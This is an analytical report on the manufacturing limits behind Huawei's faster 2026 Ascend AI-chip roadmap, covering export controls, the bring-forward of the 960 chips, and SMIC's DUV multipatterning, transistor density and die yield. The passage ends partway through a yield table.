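# Manufacturing limits behind Huawei's accelerated 2026 Ascend roadmap

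## What is an Ascend chip made of, and which parts of its manufacture are restricted?

Ascend is a family of artificial-intelligence (AI) chips that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs for training and running AI models in data centres. At its annual conference in Shanghai in September 2026, Huawei announced that the next generation, the Ascend 960, would be ready earlier than planned and that new generations would follow yearly up to the Ascend 980 in 2029, according to Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). But Huawei cannot lawfully buy from the factories that make the world's most advanced chips, and its suppliers in China cannot buy the best machines those factories use. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu (2025) repeated an earlier forecast that mainland China would trail in chipmaking technology "for a relatively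 long time".

A faster roadmap is still possible because an AI chip is assembled from parts made by several firms, and export rules restrict some of those parts much more than others.

### From design to working die

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or a finished package containing several dies, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, points out. An Ascend is a chip in the second sense. Epoch AI describes the Ascend 950, the 2026 generation, as having two logic dies at its centre, which do the arithmetic, with memory around them.

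Work on a logic die starts at Huawei and its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon. Engineers there decide how many arithmetic units the die will hold, how fast they will run and how data will reach them. They then use specialised software to turn these decisions into a geometric pattern for each layer of the die. The pattern has to suit a particular factory, because each factory has its own limits on how thin wires can be and how close together they can lie. Huawei therefore cannot move a finished design to another manufacturer without redoing much of the work.

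The main manufacturer of Ascend chips is now SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading foundry. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. Many of the logic dies in the previous model, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, the world's leading foundry.

A foundry works on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects one layer of the pattern onto the film, washes part of the film away, and then etches or fills the places left bare. Dozens of these rounds build up the transistors and, above them, the copper wires that connect them. Printing with light in this way is called lithography, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for fine work use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the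 Dutch company ASML sells, use 13.5 nanometres. A factory with only DUV machines can still make finer lines by multipatterning, which splits one layer across several exposures so that the second set of lines falls in the gaps left by the first. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones, and Epoch AI associates more multipatterning with lower throughput, higher cost and more process risk.

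Foundries sell successive generations of this technology as process nodes, with names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm". The number once referred to a length on the transistor but is now only a label, so the number of transistors per square millimetre is a better basis for comparison. Higher density lets an AI chip fit more arithmetic units in the same area, and each unit usually needs less energy. The energy a circuit uses when it switches is roughly proportional to CV², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge that the transistor and its wire take up per volt. Smaller transistors with shorter wires have less capacitance, so the chip performs more operations per watt. Since cooling limits how many watts a package can draw, this gain in efficiency matters as much as the gain in area.

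This is only a tendency, because voltage has fallen little in recent generations, thinner wires have more resistance, and a good design on an older node can outperform a poor one on a newer node. Still, Huawei starts well behind. SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, packs transistors about half as densely as the TSMC process used for Rubin, the newest generation from the American chip designer Nvidia.

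When the last layer is done, the factory tests the wafer and saws it into dies. Specks of dust and misprinted lines ruin some of them, and the share that works is the yield. Yield depends heavily on die size. If twenty fatal defects land at random on a wafer, at least 180 of 200 small dies survive, but as few as 40 of 60 large ones might. Epoch AI thinks this explains why Ascend's two logic dies shrank from about 665 mm² each in the 910C to about 400 mm² each in the 950. Huawei has not given this reason, as far as Epoch AI's account shows, but the timing fits, because the dies shrank just as the company came to depend much more on SMIC.

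### Memory, interposer and package

A logic die can hold only a small part of the data it works on. The weights of a large language model, the numbers set during training, can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the chip has to read them repeatedly. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed next to the logic die. Thousands of fine wires link the two. A normal circuit board cannot carry wires that fine, so the logic dies and memory stacks sit together on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon that contains only dense copper wiring. The size of the interposer limits how much silicon one package can hold.

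China's largest memory manufacturer, CXMT, and a smaller firm, XMC, are only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Earlier Ascend chips used Korean memory. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix alongside logic dies from TSMC.

Huawei has turned the 950 logic die into two products by pairing it with different memory. Xu presented the 950PR as a chip for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches, so slower memory does little harm. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer piece by piece and the chip rereads the model's weights at every step. The 950DT has 144 GB of memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second, while Epoch AI lists the 950PR at 128 GB and 1.6 terabytes per second.

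Huawei says the 950PR and 950DT use its own HBM, called HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 respectively. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM. In a purported photograph of the 950PR, the memory modules are too far from the logic dies for HBM and look more like LPDDR, a cheaper, slower memory common in phones. The photograph is weak evidence because its origin is uncertain, but the 950PR's bandwidth also suggests that HiBL is not HBM. The older 910C has the same memory capacity and twice the bandwidth.

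A packaging firm then mounts the tested dies and memory stacks on the interposer, adds the external connections and encloses the assembly. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as Chinese companies with decades of experience in assembly and packaging, but doesn't link any of them specifically to Ascend. Packaging can also add computing power without a better process node. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), which relays a Chinese press report, describes the 910C as two chips of the earlier 910B type joined by advanced packaging. This approach makes failures more likely, and more expensive because one bad connection can ruin two good logic dies and a set of scarce memory stacks.

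Huawei builds the finished packages into cards and servers, then links the servers into a SuperPoD, a system whose chips share one fast network and work as a single computer. The 2025 model joined up to 384 Ascend 910Cs. The Ascend 960 version will join 4,096 chips, with a total of up to a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of HBM, and Caijing reports that Huawei has developed the optical links for it. Networking was Huawei's original business, and Epoch AI says large systems are arguably where the company comes closest to Nvidia.

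### Which steps the export rules restrict

The US government first restricted Huawei as a customer, then its foundry, then whole classes of chipmaking machines, and finally memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that runs export controls, began with *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which took effect on 16 May 2019. It added Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, to the Entity List, the bureau's register of organisations that need special scrutiny. Supplying them with items subject to US export rules now required a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. The bureau cited an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran as grounds for the listing.

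Those rules generally did not cover a wafer made in Taiwan, even if it was made partly with American machines. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) therefore extended its control to certain foreign-made items that the supplier knows are going to Huawei. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, this first version covered only products that Huawei had itself designed or produced, or that derived from its technology or software. This included an Ascend die made by a foreign foundry with American equipment, but Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed that limit in August 2020. Since then the control has applied whenever a foreign-made item of the specified kinds will go into something that Huawei makes, buys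 or orders, or when Huawei is a party to the deal.

Epoch AI writes that Huawei got around the rules in 2024 by acquiring roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Past Ascend output is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can make by themselves.

In December 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC and ten related companies, including the packaging specialist SJ Semiconductor, to its Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). The bureau would presume against licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, expressly including EUV technology, and would decide on everything else case by case. This wording seems to have left DUV machines outside the presumption, even though they can print advanced chips with multipatterning. They also print older, coarser chips, so it is hard to argue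 that they are uniquely required for advanced ones.

Later rules covered categories of equipment as well as named companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes these rules. A rule of 7 October 2022 restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, exports of certain machines essential for making advanced chips, and some activities by US persons that support such production. Two more rules in October 2023 added machines to the restrictions and adjusted the performance thresholds for AI chips. These thresholds partly help Huawei, because they keep many Nvidia products from Chinese customers who might otherwise prefer them.

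According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), the December 2024 rule introduced controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of related software, and a companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Some of the new controls cover machines made outside the United States with American technology or components, so they also reach suppliers in allied countries. The bureau also clarified that a licence key for chip-design software is subject to the same controls as the software it unlocks, which affects Huawei's own design work.

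The change that mattered most for Ascend was a new set of controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which exporters had to comply with from 31 December 2024. According to Thompson Hine, another law firm, the controls cover American HBM and foreign-produced HBM that falls under US rules, with an exception for some shipments involving US-owned or allied-owned companies in the restricted countries. Huawei was left with stacks that Chinese firms had bought in advance, smuggled stacks, and whatever CXMT and XMC could make.

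In a 2026 assessment, Epoch AI still considers lithography machines and HBM the restricted inputs that hold Ascend back. Packaging is much less restricted, and much of the equipment for bonding dies together is not explicitly controlled. The restrictions are thus tightest on SMIC's transistor production and CXMT's memory production. Huawei is less constrained in circuit design, packaging and the network between chips.

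### Performance per chip and number of chips

These limits affect both the performance of each chip and the number of chips produced. Performance depends on transistor density, how much silicon and memory the package holds, and the quality of the design. The number of chips depends on how many wafers SMIC can process, yields at every stage, and the supply of HBM. The total computing power Huawei delivers is the performance per chip multiplied by the number of chips.

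Epoch AI measures that total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would have the same peak speed. A 950DT reaches 1 PFLOPS (a thousand trillion calculations per second) in the 8-bit number format FP8, and an H100 reaches about 2, so two million 950DTs would count as roughly one million H100s. This compares only peak speeds, and memory, network and software determine how much of that speed a customer gets.

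Raising performance per chip can reduce the number of chips. If Huawei doubles a chip's speed by putting twice as much logic silicon into the package, with the same process and yield, each wafer supplies half as many chips and the computing power per wafer does not change. Likewise, if each chip uses twice as much HBM, a fixed supply of HBM is enough for only half as many chips. A denser process or a more efficient circuit avoids this trade-off, so how Huawei speeds up its chips matters as much as the speed it announces. The September 2026 roadmap gave release dates and specifications, but the company was more guarded about volume a few weeks later. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in October that Eric Xu said Huawei still could not fully meet domestic demand for Ascend.

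## What did Huawei bring forward in September 2026?

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented a timetable for Ascend up to 2028 at the company's annual Huawei Connect conference on 18 September 2025. David Wang (Wang Tao in Chinese), also a rotating chairman, revised it on 17 September 2026 in a keynote whose English title is *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*. Wang moved the dates of the Ascend 960 generation and added a new generation, the Ascend 980, to the end of the timetable.

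### The two roadmaps

Xu announced four chips in 2025: the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the Ascend 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028. In general, Huawei would "follow a 1-year release cycle and double compute with each release". The 960 was to have twice the computing power, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect ports of the 950. Huawei was still working out parts of the 970, but planned for it to have twice the speed and interconnect bandwidth of the 960 and at least 1.5 times the memory bandwidth.

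Wang split the 960 into a DT and a PR version, as Huawei had done with the 950. According to Huawei's press text, which Caijing carries in Chinese, the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The 970 is still due in 2028, and Huawei has not said that it will come any sooner. The 980 follows in 2029. Huawei did not name a quarter for either chip.

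The table compares the two plans. The speeds of the 950 and 970 are Xu's. The memory figures for the 950PR come from *Ascend 910*, an online reference page that draws on Huawei's white paper for the 950. Those for the 970 come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, which describes the 2025 plan. The figures for the two 960 chips come from 李 (2026), *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, a report from the conference for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. A blank means Huawei gave no figure.

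| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Date in the 2026 keynote | FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 (single 960) | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 (single 960) | Q3 2027 | | 8 | | |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 | 14.4 |
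| 980 | | 2029 | | | | |

Huawei's press text lists 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8 for a SuperPoD of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, but gives no speed for an individual chip. The total works out to just under 2 PFLOPS per chip, in line with the figure 李 reports for the 960DT.

Huawei therefore brought the 960DT forward without improving on what it had promised. The chip's speeds are exactly those Xu gave for the 960 in 2025. The doubled performance in the press text is relative to the 950, and Xu had already promised it. The memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second was probably in the 2025 plan too, even though doubling the 950DT's 4 would give only 8. Tom's Hardware lists 14.4 terabytes per second for the 970, which is exactly 1.5 times 9.6, the minimum increase Xu had announced.

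The 960PR's 8 PFLOPS in FP4, by contrast, is twice what Xu planned for the 960 and equal to what he planned for the 970 a year later. The two 950 chips share one logic die, but the twofold gap in FP4 speed between the 960DT and 960PR suggests that they will not. The gap also makes Huawei's promise for 2028 ambiguous, because the company says only that computing specifications will "continue to double" with the 970 and 980. Doubling the 960DT's FP4 speed would give the 8 PFLOPS of the old plan, while doubling the 960PR's would give 16.

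Peddie (2026), a graphics hardware analyst, cautions in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the announced numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet. The 8 PFLOPS figure is probably one of them, because it is missing from Huawei's press text.

### What the dates measure

Both claims of an early arrival rely on the single date Huawei gave in 2025 for the whole 960 series, the fourth quarter of 2027. Neither the DT nor the PR had a separate date, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), an analysis by Tencent's technology news desk. Outsiders cannot tell whether Huawei had always planned to release one before the other, as it did with the two 950 chips, which it scheduled three quarters apart. If the 2027 date was for completing the series, the later chip is the one to compare, and the series is one quarter early. If it was for the first 960 chip, the gain is three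 quarters.

The new release dates are also unevenly spaced. If the 950DT arrives on schedule in the fourth quarter of 2026, its successor, which is twice as fast, would be ready one quarter later. The 970 would follow four to seven quarters after that, depending on when in 2028 Huawei releases it. "One generation a year" is accurate as a count of new model numbers in each calendar year, but a customer who buys a 950DT system at the end of 2026 may see it superseded within months.

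It is unclear what will happen in the first quarter of 2027. Huawei's press text uses the word 就绪 ("ready"), but news reports use other terms. AsiaOne (2026), in *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, reports that Huawei will launch the 960DT in that quarter. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, calls it a release. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, published shortly before the keynote, expected the 960 to be commercially available at some point in 2027.

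These milestones can be far apart. The foundry first returns a handful of sample chips, which engineers test, and they often have to correct the design. The company then qualifies the design by checking that the chip runs reliably for long periods at the intended speed and temperature. Selected customers may receive early units at this stage to adapt their software. A public launch can happen before or after qualification, with very few chips in stock. Volume shipping comes last because it requires a steady supply of good dies, memory and packages, as well as servers to put them in. A company could fairly call its chip ready at any point from qualification onward.

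腾讯科技 leans towards the earlier end of that range. It argues that Huawei wants customers to evaluate the next product earlier, while deliveries of the 950 begin. On this reading, large buyers can test a 960DT that is ready in early 2027 and plan around it, which has commercial value even if few of them can buy it yet.

The reported sale dates of complete systems support this reading, although the reports disagree. According to 李, the air-cooled Ascend 960 SuperPoD goes on sale in the second quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the third. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), relaying another Chinese newspaper, puts them in the third and fourth quarters. Huawei's press text gives neither pair of dates. In both accounts, customers must wait at least a quarter after the 960DT is ready to buy a SuperPoD that contains it.

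Xu's 2025 plan also scheduled a 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027. According to 李, the systems would arrive one or two quarters before that, while according to 董, the air-cooled version would be one quarter early and the liquid-cooled version on time. The comparison is rough because the system Wang presented has far fewer chips than the one in the 2025 plan. Still, "three quarters early" refers to when the chip will be ready, and buyers of whole systems should expect a smaller gain.

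No later announcement has settled the matter. *Ascend 910*, which tracks Huawei's statements about the series, lists no revision of the September dates, but its newest entries are from September 2026.

### Did the 950 chips arrive on time?

Huawei's short record with the previous generation is the best available check on the new dates. Xu promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, both in computing cards and in SuperPoD servers. *Ascend 910* records that the Atlas 350, a card with one 950PR, went on sale on 20 March 2026, so Huawei met the date for the card with eleven days to spare.

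But the Atlas 350 was slower than the chip Xu had described. Manufacturers sort finished chips into grades, called bins, by how many of their cores work and how fast they run. The 950 design has 36 cores for matrix arithmetic, the main work of an AI chip. According to *Ascend 910*, Huawei's white paper lists the 950PR with 32 or 28 of these cores, and the Atlas 350 uses the 28-core bin. It reaches 0.80 PFLOPS in FP8 and 1.56 in FP4, about a fifth below the 1 and 2 that Xu gave for the series, and has 112 GB of memory instead of 128. The 32-core bin is also below Xu's figures, at 0.92 and 1.78 PFLOPS.

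| Version | Matrix cores | FP8 speed (PFLOPS) | FP4 speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced for the 950 series in 2025 | | 1 | 2 | |
| 950DT, top bin | 36 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 144 |
| 950PR, higher bin | 32 | 0.92 | 1.78 | 128 |
| 950PR, lower bin (Atlas 350 card) | 28 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 112 |

Chipmakers commonly sell chips with some cores switched off, which lets them use dies they would otherwise throw away because of a defect in one or two cores. Huawei has not explained its choice of bins, but a supplier short of good dies has a strong reason to design its products this way. As a result, the 960 can launch on the promised date even if the version on sale falls well short of the headline speed.

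The 950DT is harder to judge because it was planned for the fourth quarter of 2026, which had not ended by early December. Huawei seemed to be keeping to the plan in June. TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026) reported that Huawei vice president Chen Lin said that month that the chip would reach Huawei Cloud, the company's computing rental service, later in the year. In July Huawei exhibited a working Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the system that Xu had said would use the 950DT. According to 董, it held 1,024 chips, an eighth of the 8,192 in the full configuration planned for the fourth quarter.

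In September, Wang announced that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were already in commercial use at scale. If those systems contain the 950DT, the chip reached customers before its planned quarter. But the press text does not specify the version, and the systems could instead contain the 950PR, which Xu had also promised in SuperPoD servers. Wang did not say how many had gone to customers. In Huawei's press text, the more than 1,000 deployed SuperPoDs use the older 910C, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports the same, so 董 is mistaken in assigning them to the 950.

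One card was on time in a reduced version, and one chip is on time or early. That is a respectable record for a company cut off from the best factories, and it gives some reason to believe that a 960DT will exist in early 2027. It is much weaker evidence of how many there will be, or in which bins.

### A yearly cycle beside Nvidia's

Huawei's schedule of one new generation a year matches Nvidia's pace, judging by the dates Xu gave in the 2025 keynote. Xu put Nvidia's NVL144 system in the second half of 2026 and its successor, the NVL576, in 2027, which means Nvidia also releases a new system about once a year. This contradicts TechRadar's claim that Huawei's competitors move more slowly.

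Xu said that a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 but 6.7 times the computing power, which means that each Nvidia processor, as Xu counts them, is about 8.5 times as fast as a 950DT. Under the 2025 specifications, speed would double twice between the 950DT and the 970, so an Ascend chip of 2028 would be roughly half as fast as an Nvidia processor of 2026. Releasing the 960DT three quarters sooner shortens Huawei's delay a little for one generation, but as long as both companies release faster chips every year, Huawei closes the gap only if its chips improve by a larger factor than Nvidia's each time.

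### What Huawei said about the causes

In its press text, Huawei gives a single reason for the new 960 dates, that "development progress exceeded expectations" (研发进度超出预期). It mentions the Tau law, its proposal to measure progress by the time that signals and data take, only later, when it discusses the 970 and 980. Those chips are to double their computing specifications "relying on the Tau law's direction of innovation" (依托τ定律的创新方向).

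Several reports merged the two statements. 李 writes that the early readiness of the Ascend chips is inseparable from the Tau law, and the article's headline credits the law with the doubled performance. 腾讯科技's headline likewise presents the nine months gained as progress for the Tau law. This may turn out to be true, but the sentence about early readiness is 李's own, not a quotation from Wang, whose reported explanation in the same article is again that development went better than expected. In the keynote, Huawei gave the Tau law as the basis for its 2028 and 2029 chips, but not for those of 2027.

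"Development exceeded expectations" could mean that engineers finished the design sooner, needed fewer corrections after the first samples, or reused more of the 950 than planned. The date Huawei gave in 2025 may also have been cautious, since a late target carries little risk for a company under sanctions and makes it easier to deliver good news later. An advanced chip usually needs most of a year to be ready for customers after the foundry receives the design. For a 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, Huawei must have completed most of the design by about the middle of 2026, so it had probably gained most of the time well before Wang announced the earlier date.

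These explanations all concern chip design. Huawei did not attribute the earlier dates to a better process at SMIC, higher yields or a larger memory supply, and finishing a design early does not by itself bring about any of these.

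## How far can SMIC shrink transistors, and how many good dies can it make?

SMIC has to print Ascend dies with DUV machines. The finest lines in N+3, its best mass-production process, are less than half as far apart as the closest lines those machines can print in one exposure. SMIC therefore uses multipatterning, which takes longer, costs more and lowers yield.

### How DUV machines print lines 32 nanometres apart

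The pitch of a repeating pattern is the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch a machine can print in one exposure is, in theory, λ/(2NA), where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, expresses how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines, called "immersion" machines because they hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, reach an NA of 1.35. With 193 nm light, the theoretical limit is 193/2.7, or about 71 nm. The limit in production is closer to 80 nm.

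The transistors in N+3 are FinFETs, in which current flows through thin upright fins of silicon, and these fins stand about 32 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, worked out how SMIC probably makes them. With colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, they cut thin slices from the Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone processor of late 2025, and examined them under an electron microscope. The spacing of the fins fits the following sequence:

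1. The machine prints parallel lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which is easy for DUV, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer as a row of ridges.
2. The factory coats the ridges with a thin, even film and then etches straight down. The film disappears from the flat surfaces but stays on both sides of every ridge.
3. The factory removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge was, so the pitch is 64 nm.
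4. The walls serve as new ridges, and the factory repeats the coating, etching and removal. The pitch is now 32 nm.
5. The factory etches this pattern into the silicon underneath.

One round of coating gives self-aligned double patterning, and two rounds give self-aligned quadruple patterning. "Self-aligned" means the film sets the position of the new lines, so no second exposure has to line up with the first.

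Self-alignment still requires extra exposures, because it produces only long, unbroken, parallel lines and a circuit needs lines that stop and start. The factory exposes the wafer again, often several times for one layer, to cut the lines to the design. Each cut has to land within a few nanometres of its target, or it damages the line next to it.

A foundry that cannot freely buy more lithography machines loses output with every exposure it adds. Suppose a machine can make 120,000 exposures a month. It can process 3,000 wafers if each needs 40 exposures, but only 2,000 if each needs 60. Each exposure also needs its own mask, the plate that carries the pattern, and further rounds of coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. These added steps lower yield because their losses compound. If 30 added steps each ruin 0.5% of the dies, about 86% (0.995³⁰) survive.

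Any error in the width of the first ridges makes the self-aligned lines and the gaps between them uneven. In the lowest wiring layer of the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner measured line widths that alternate between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm. Quadruple patterning tends to produce this kind of alternation.

### What analysts found in N+3

SMIC has not published a roadmap that identifies these processes (TechInsights, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*), so outsiders learn about them mainly by buying Huawei products and cutting up the chips. TechInsights, which specialises in this work, found SMIC's older N+2 process in a Huawei phone in August 2023. A May 2025 Huawei laptop was rumoured to use a better process, but TechInsights found N+2 again (*Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology*, 2025). At the end of that year, TechInsights identified N+3 in the Kirin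 9030 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

Ahmad and Wagner compared that chip with a budget phone processor made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV lithography. N+3 came out slightly denser, at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) against 107.7. SMIC owes much of that to design choices that save space:

- Each transistor has two fins where early FinFETs had three or four. This makes the cell shorter but gives the transistor less current to drive its wires.
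- The electrical contact to the gate, the part that switches the transistor on and off, sits directly above the active part of the transistor instead of beside it.
- Neighbouring cells are one gate position apart instead of two.

N6 also uses two fins and the narrow gap in its dense version, but not the contact above the transistor. TSMC offers a faster three-fin version, which designers use for the circuits that limit clock speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin kind in the parts of the Kirin 9030 they sampled.

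The lowest wiring layer in N+3 has a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in current products made on Intel's far more advanced 18A process. Ahmad and Wagner warn against reading much into this comparison. That layer only connects transistors within a cell, and Intel can use looser wiring because it has moved the power lines to the back of the wafer. TSMC's N6 uses a pitch of about 40 nm in the same layer, made with double patterning. SMIC thus reaches roughly N6 density with a harder manufacturing sequence.

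SMIC lags further in performance than in density. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. The gap reflects both Apple's better core designs and TSMC's newer processes. The comparison is still relevant to Ascend because cooling also limits AI chips.

Sources label N+3 differently. Ahmad and Wagner call it a third-generation 7 nm process, whereas TechInsights called it SMIC's 5 nm process before seeing it. After the teardown, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, as quoted by 3DTested, wrote that N+3 "remains substantially less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, and the measurements support his assessment.

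### Why Huawei counts 155 million transistors where others count 113

Huawei gives a much higher density for the same process. Tingbo He, president of Huawei's semiconductor unit, puts the Kirin generation before folding at 155 MTr/mm² in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026). The paper includes the formula behind this figure, so the two densities can be reconciled.

Logic circuits consist of standard cells, small blocks of equal height laid out in rows. Gates cross each row at a fixed spacing, called the gate pitch. Each gate position has room for one n-type and one p-type transistor, so Huawei calculates density as 2/(gate pitch × cell height). Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm. These values give 154 MTr/mm² in Huawei's formula, nearly the published figure. Huawei and the teardown analysts therefore agree on the physical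 dimensions and differ only in how they count transistors.

Real cells leave some gate positions empty to separate neighbouring cells. A two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest logic cells, has four transistors but takes up three positions, which is 1.33 transistors per position instead of 2. Ahmad and Wagner use the industry's usual measure, the Bohr metric, which gives NAND gates a weight of 60% and scan flip-flops, larger cells that store one bit, a weight of 40%. Their result corresponds to about 1.47 transistors per position, so Huawei's count, which uses 2, is about 36% higher. Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting also calculated a correction of 35.7%, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026).

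Both numbers assume that cells fill the rows completely, so they overstate the density of a whole die. He puts the actual use of area in Huawei's Kirin designs at 68%, which would reduce 155 to about 105 and 113 to about 77. This does not affect comparisons between processes as long as the same formula is used for both. N6 would come to 146 by Huawei's method, so N+3 is about 5% denser than N6 by either method. Comparing Huawei's 155 with a TSMC figure calculated the usual way makes SMIC's process look about a third denser than it is.

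### How much further DUV can go

SMIC has not disclosed any dimensions for N+4, its next process. Ahmad and Wagner estimated them by considering which of N+3's dimensions could still shrink. They think SMIC could remove one of the five wiring tracks inside each cell, reduce the cell height to 198 nm and tighten the gate pitch to 54 nm. This would give a density of 137.8 MTr/mm², 21.5% more than N+3. Epoch AI expects a 20% increase and uses a figure of 137 MTr/mm², so its estimate is probably based on the same analysis rather than independent confirmation.

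For N+5, Ahmad and Wagner sketch a process that moves power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done, and reaches 163.6.

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density, usual count (MTr/mm²) | Density, Huawei's formula (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 108 | 146 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113 | 154 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 54 | 198 | 138 | 187 |
| SMIC N+5 (estimate) | 53 | 170 | 164 | 222 |
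| TSMC N3P | | | 224 | |

Manufacturing difficulty grows faster than transistor density. In N+3, only the lowest of the first three wiring layers needs quadruple patterning. A shorter cell would reduce the third layer's pitch to about 35 nm, which also requires quadruple patterning, and the second layer would probably need it too unless SMIC gave up some routing freedom. Ahmad and Wagner expect the move to N+4 to take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3, cost more and leave less room for error. TechInsights identified N+2 in August 2023 and N+3 in December 2025, 28 months apart. If N+4 takes at least as long, it will appear in a phone no earlier than April 2028, leaving little time to produce a much larger AI die that year.

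Huawei sounds more pessimistic about shrinking transistors than these outsiders. In He (2026), *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, the company's chip chief writes that shrinking past the 7 nm node "requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which cannot be accessed". If this means that shrinking further without EUV is physically impossible, the estimates for N+4 and N+5 contradict it, since Intel reached a gate pitch of 54 nm without EUV. The claim is more plausible if it means that doing so is uneconomical. The chip chief also argues for Huawei's alternative, LogicFolding, and so has a reason to describe conventional shrinking as unavailable.

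Epoch AI dates TSMC's A16 process to 2028 and A14 to 2029, and expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout the forecast. SMIC's N+4 would roughly match TSMC's N5, which TSMC was already using to make chips for Apple and Huawei in 2020.

### Why smaller dies give more working silicon

Density says how much fits on a die, but the number of dies that work depends on defects. If fatal defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A contains D × A of them on average. The chance that it contains none is

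Y = exp(−D × A),

which is the yield. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that gets 50% of its small dies right gets only 25% of dies twice as large.

No measured yield for N+3 is public. As an example, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Kirin die, which implies a defect density (D) of about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, the yield would be 18% for the Ascend 910C's roughly 665 mm² logic dies (exp(−0.26 × 6.65)) and 35% for the Ascend 950's roughly 400 mm² dies (exp(−0.26 × 4)). A 300 mm wafer fits about 80 whole dies of the larger size or 143 of the smaller. The table shows how many of them would be good, with a better and a worse process for comparison.

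| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51% | 67% | 41 | 96 |
| 0.26 | 18% | 35% | 14 | 50 |
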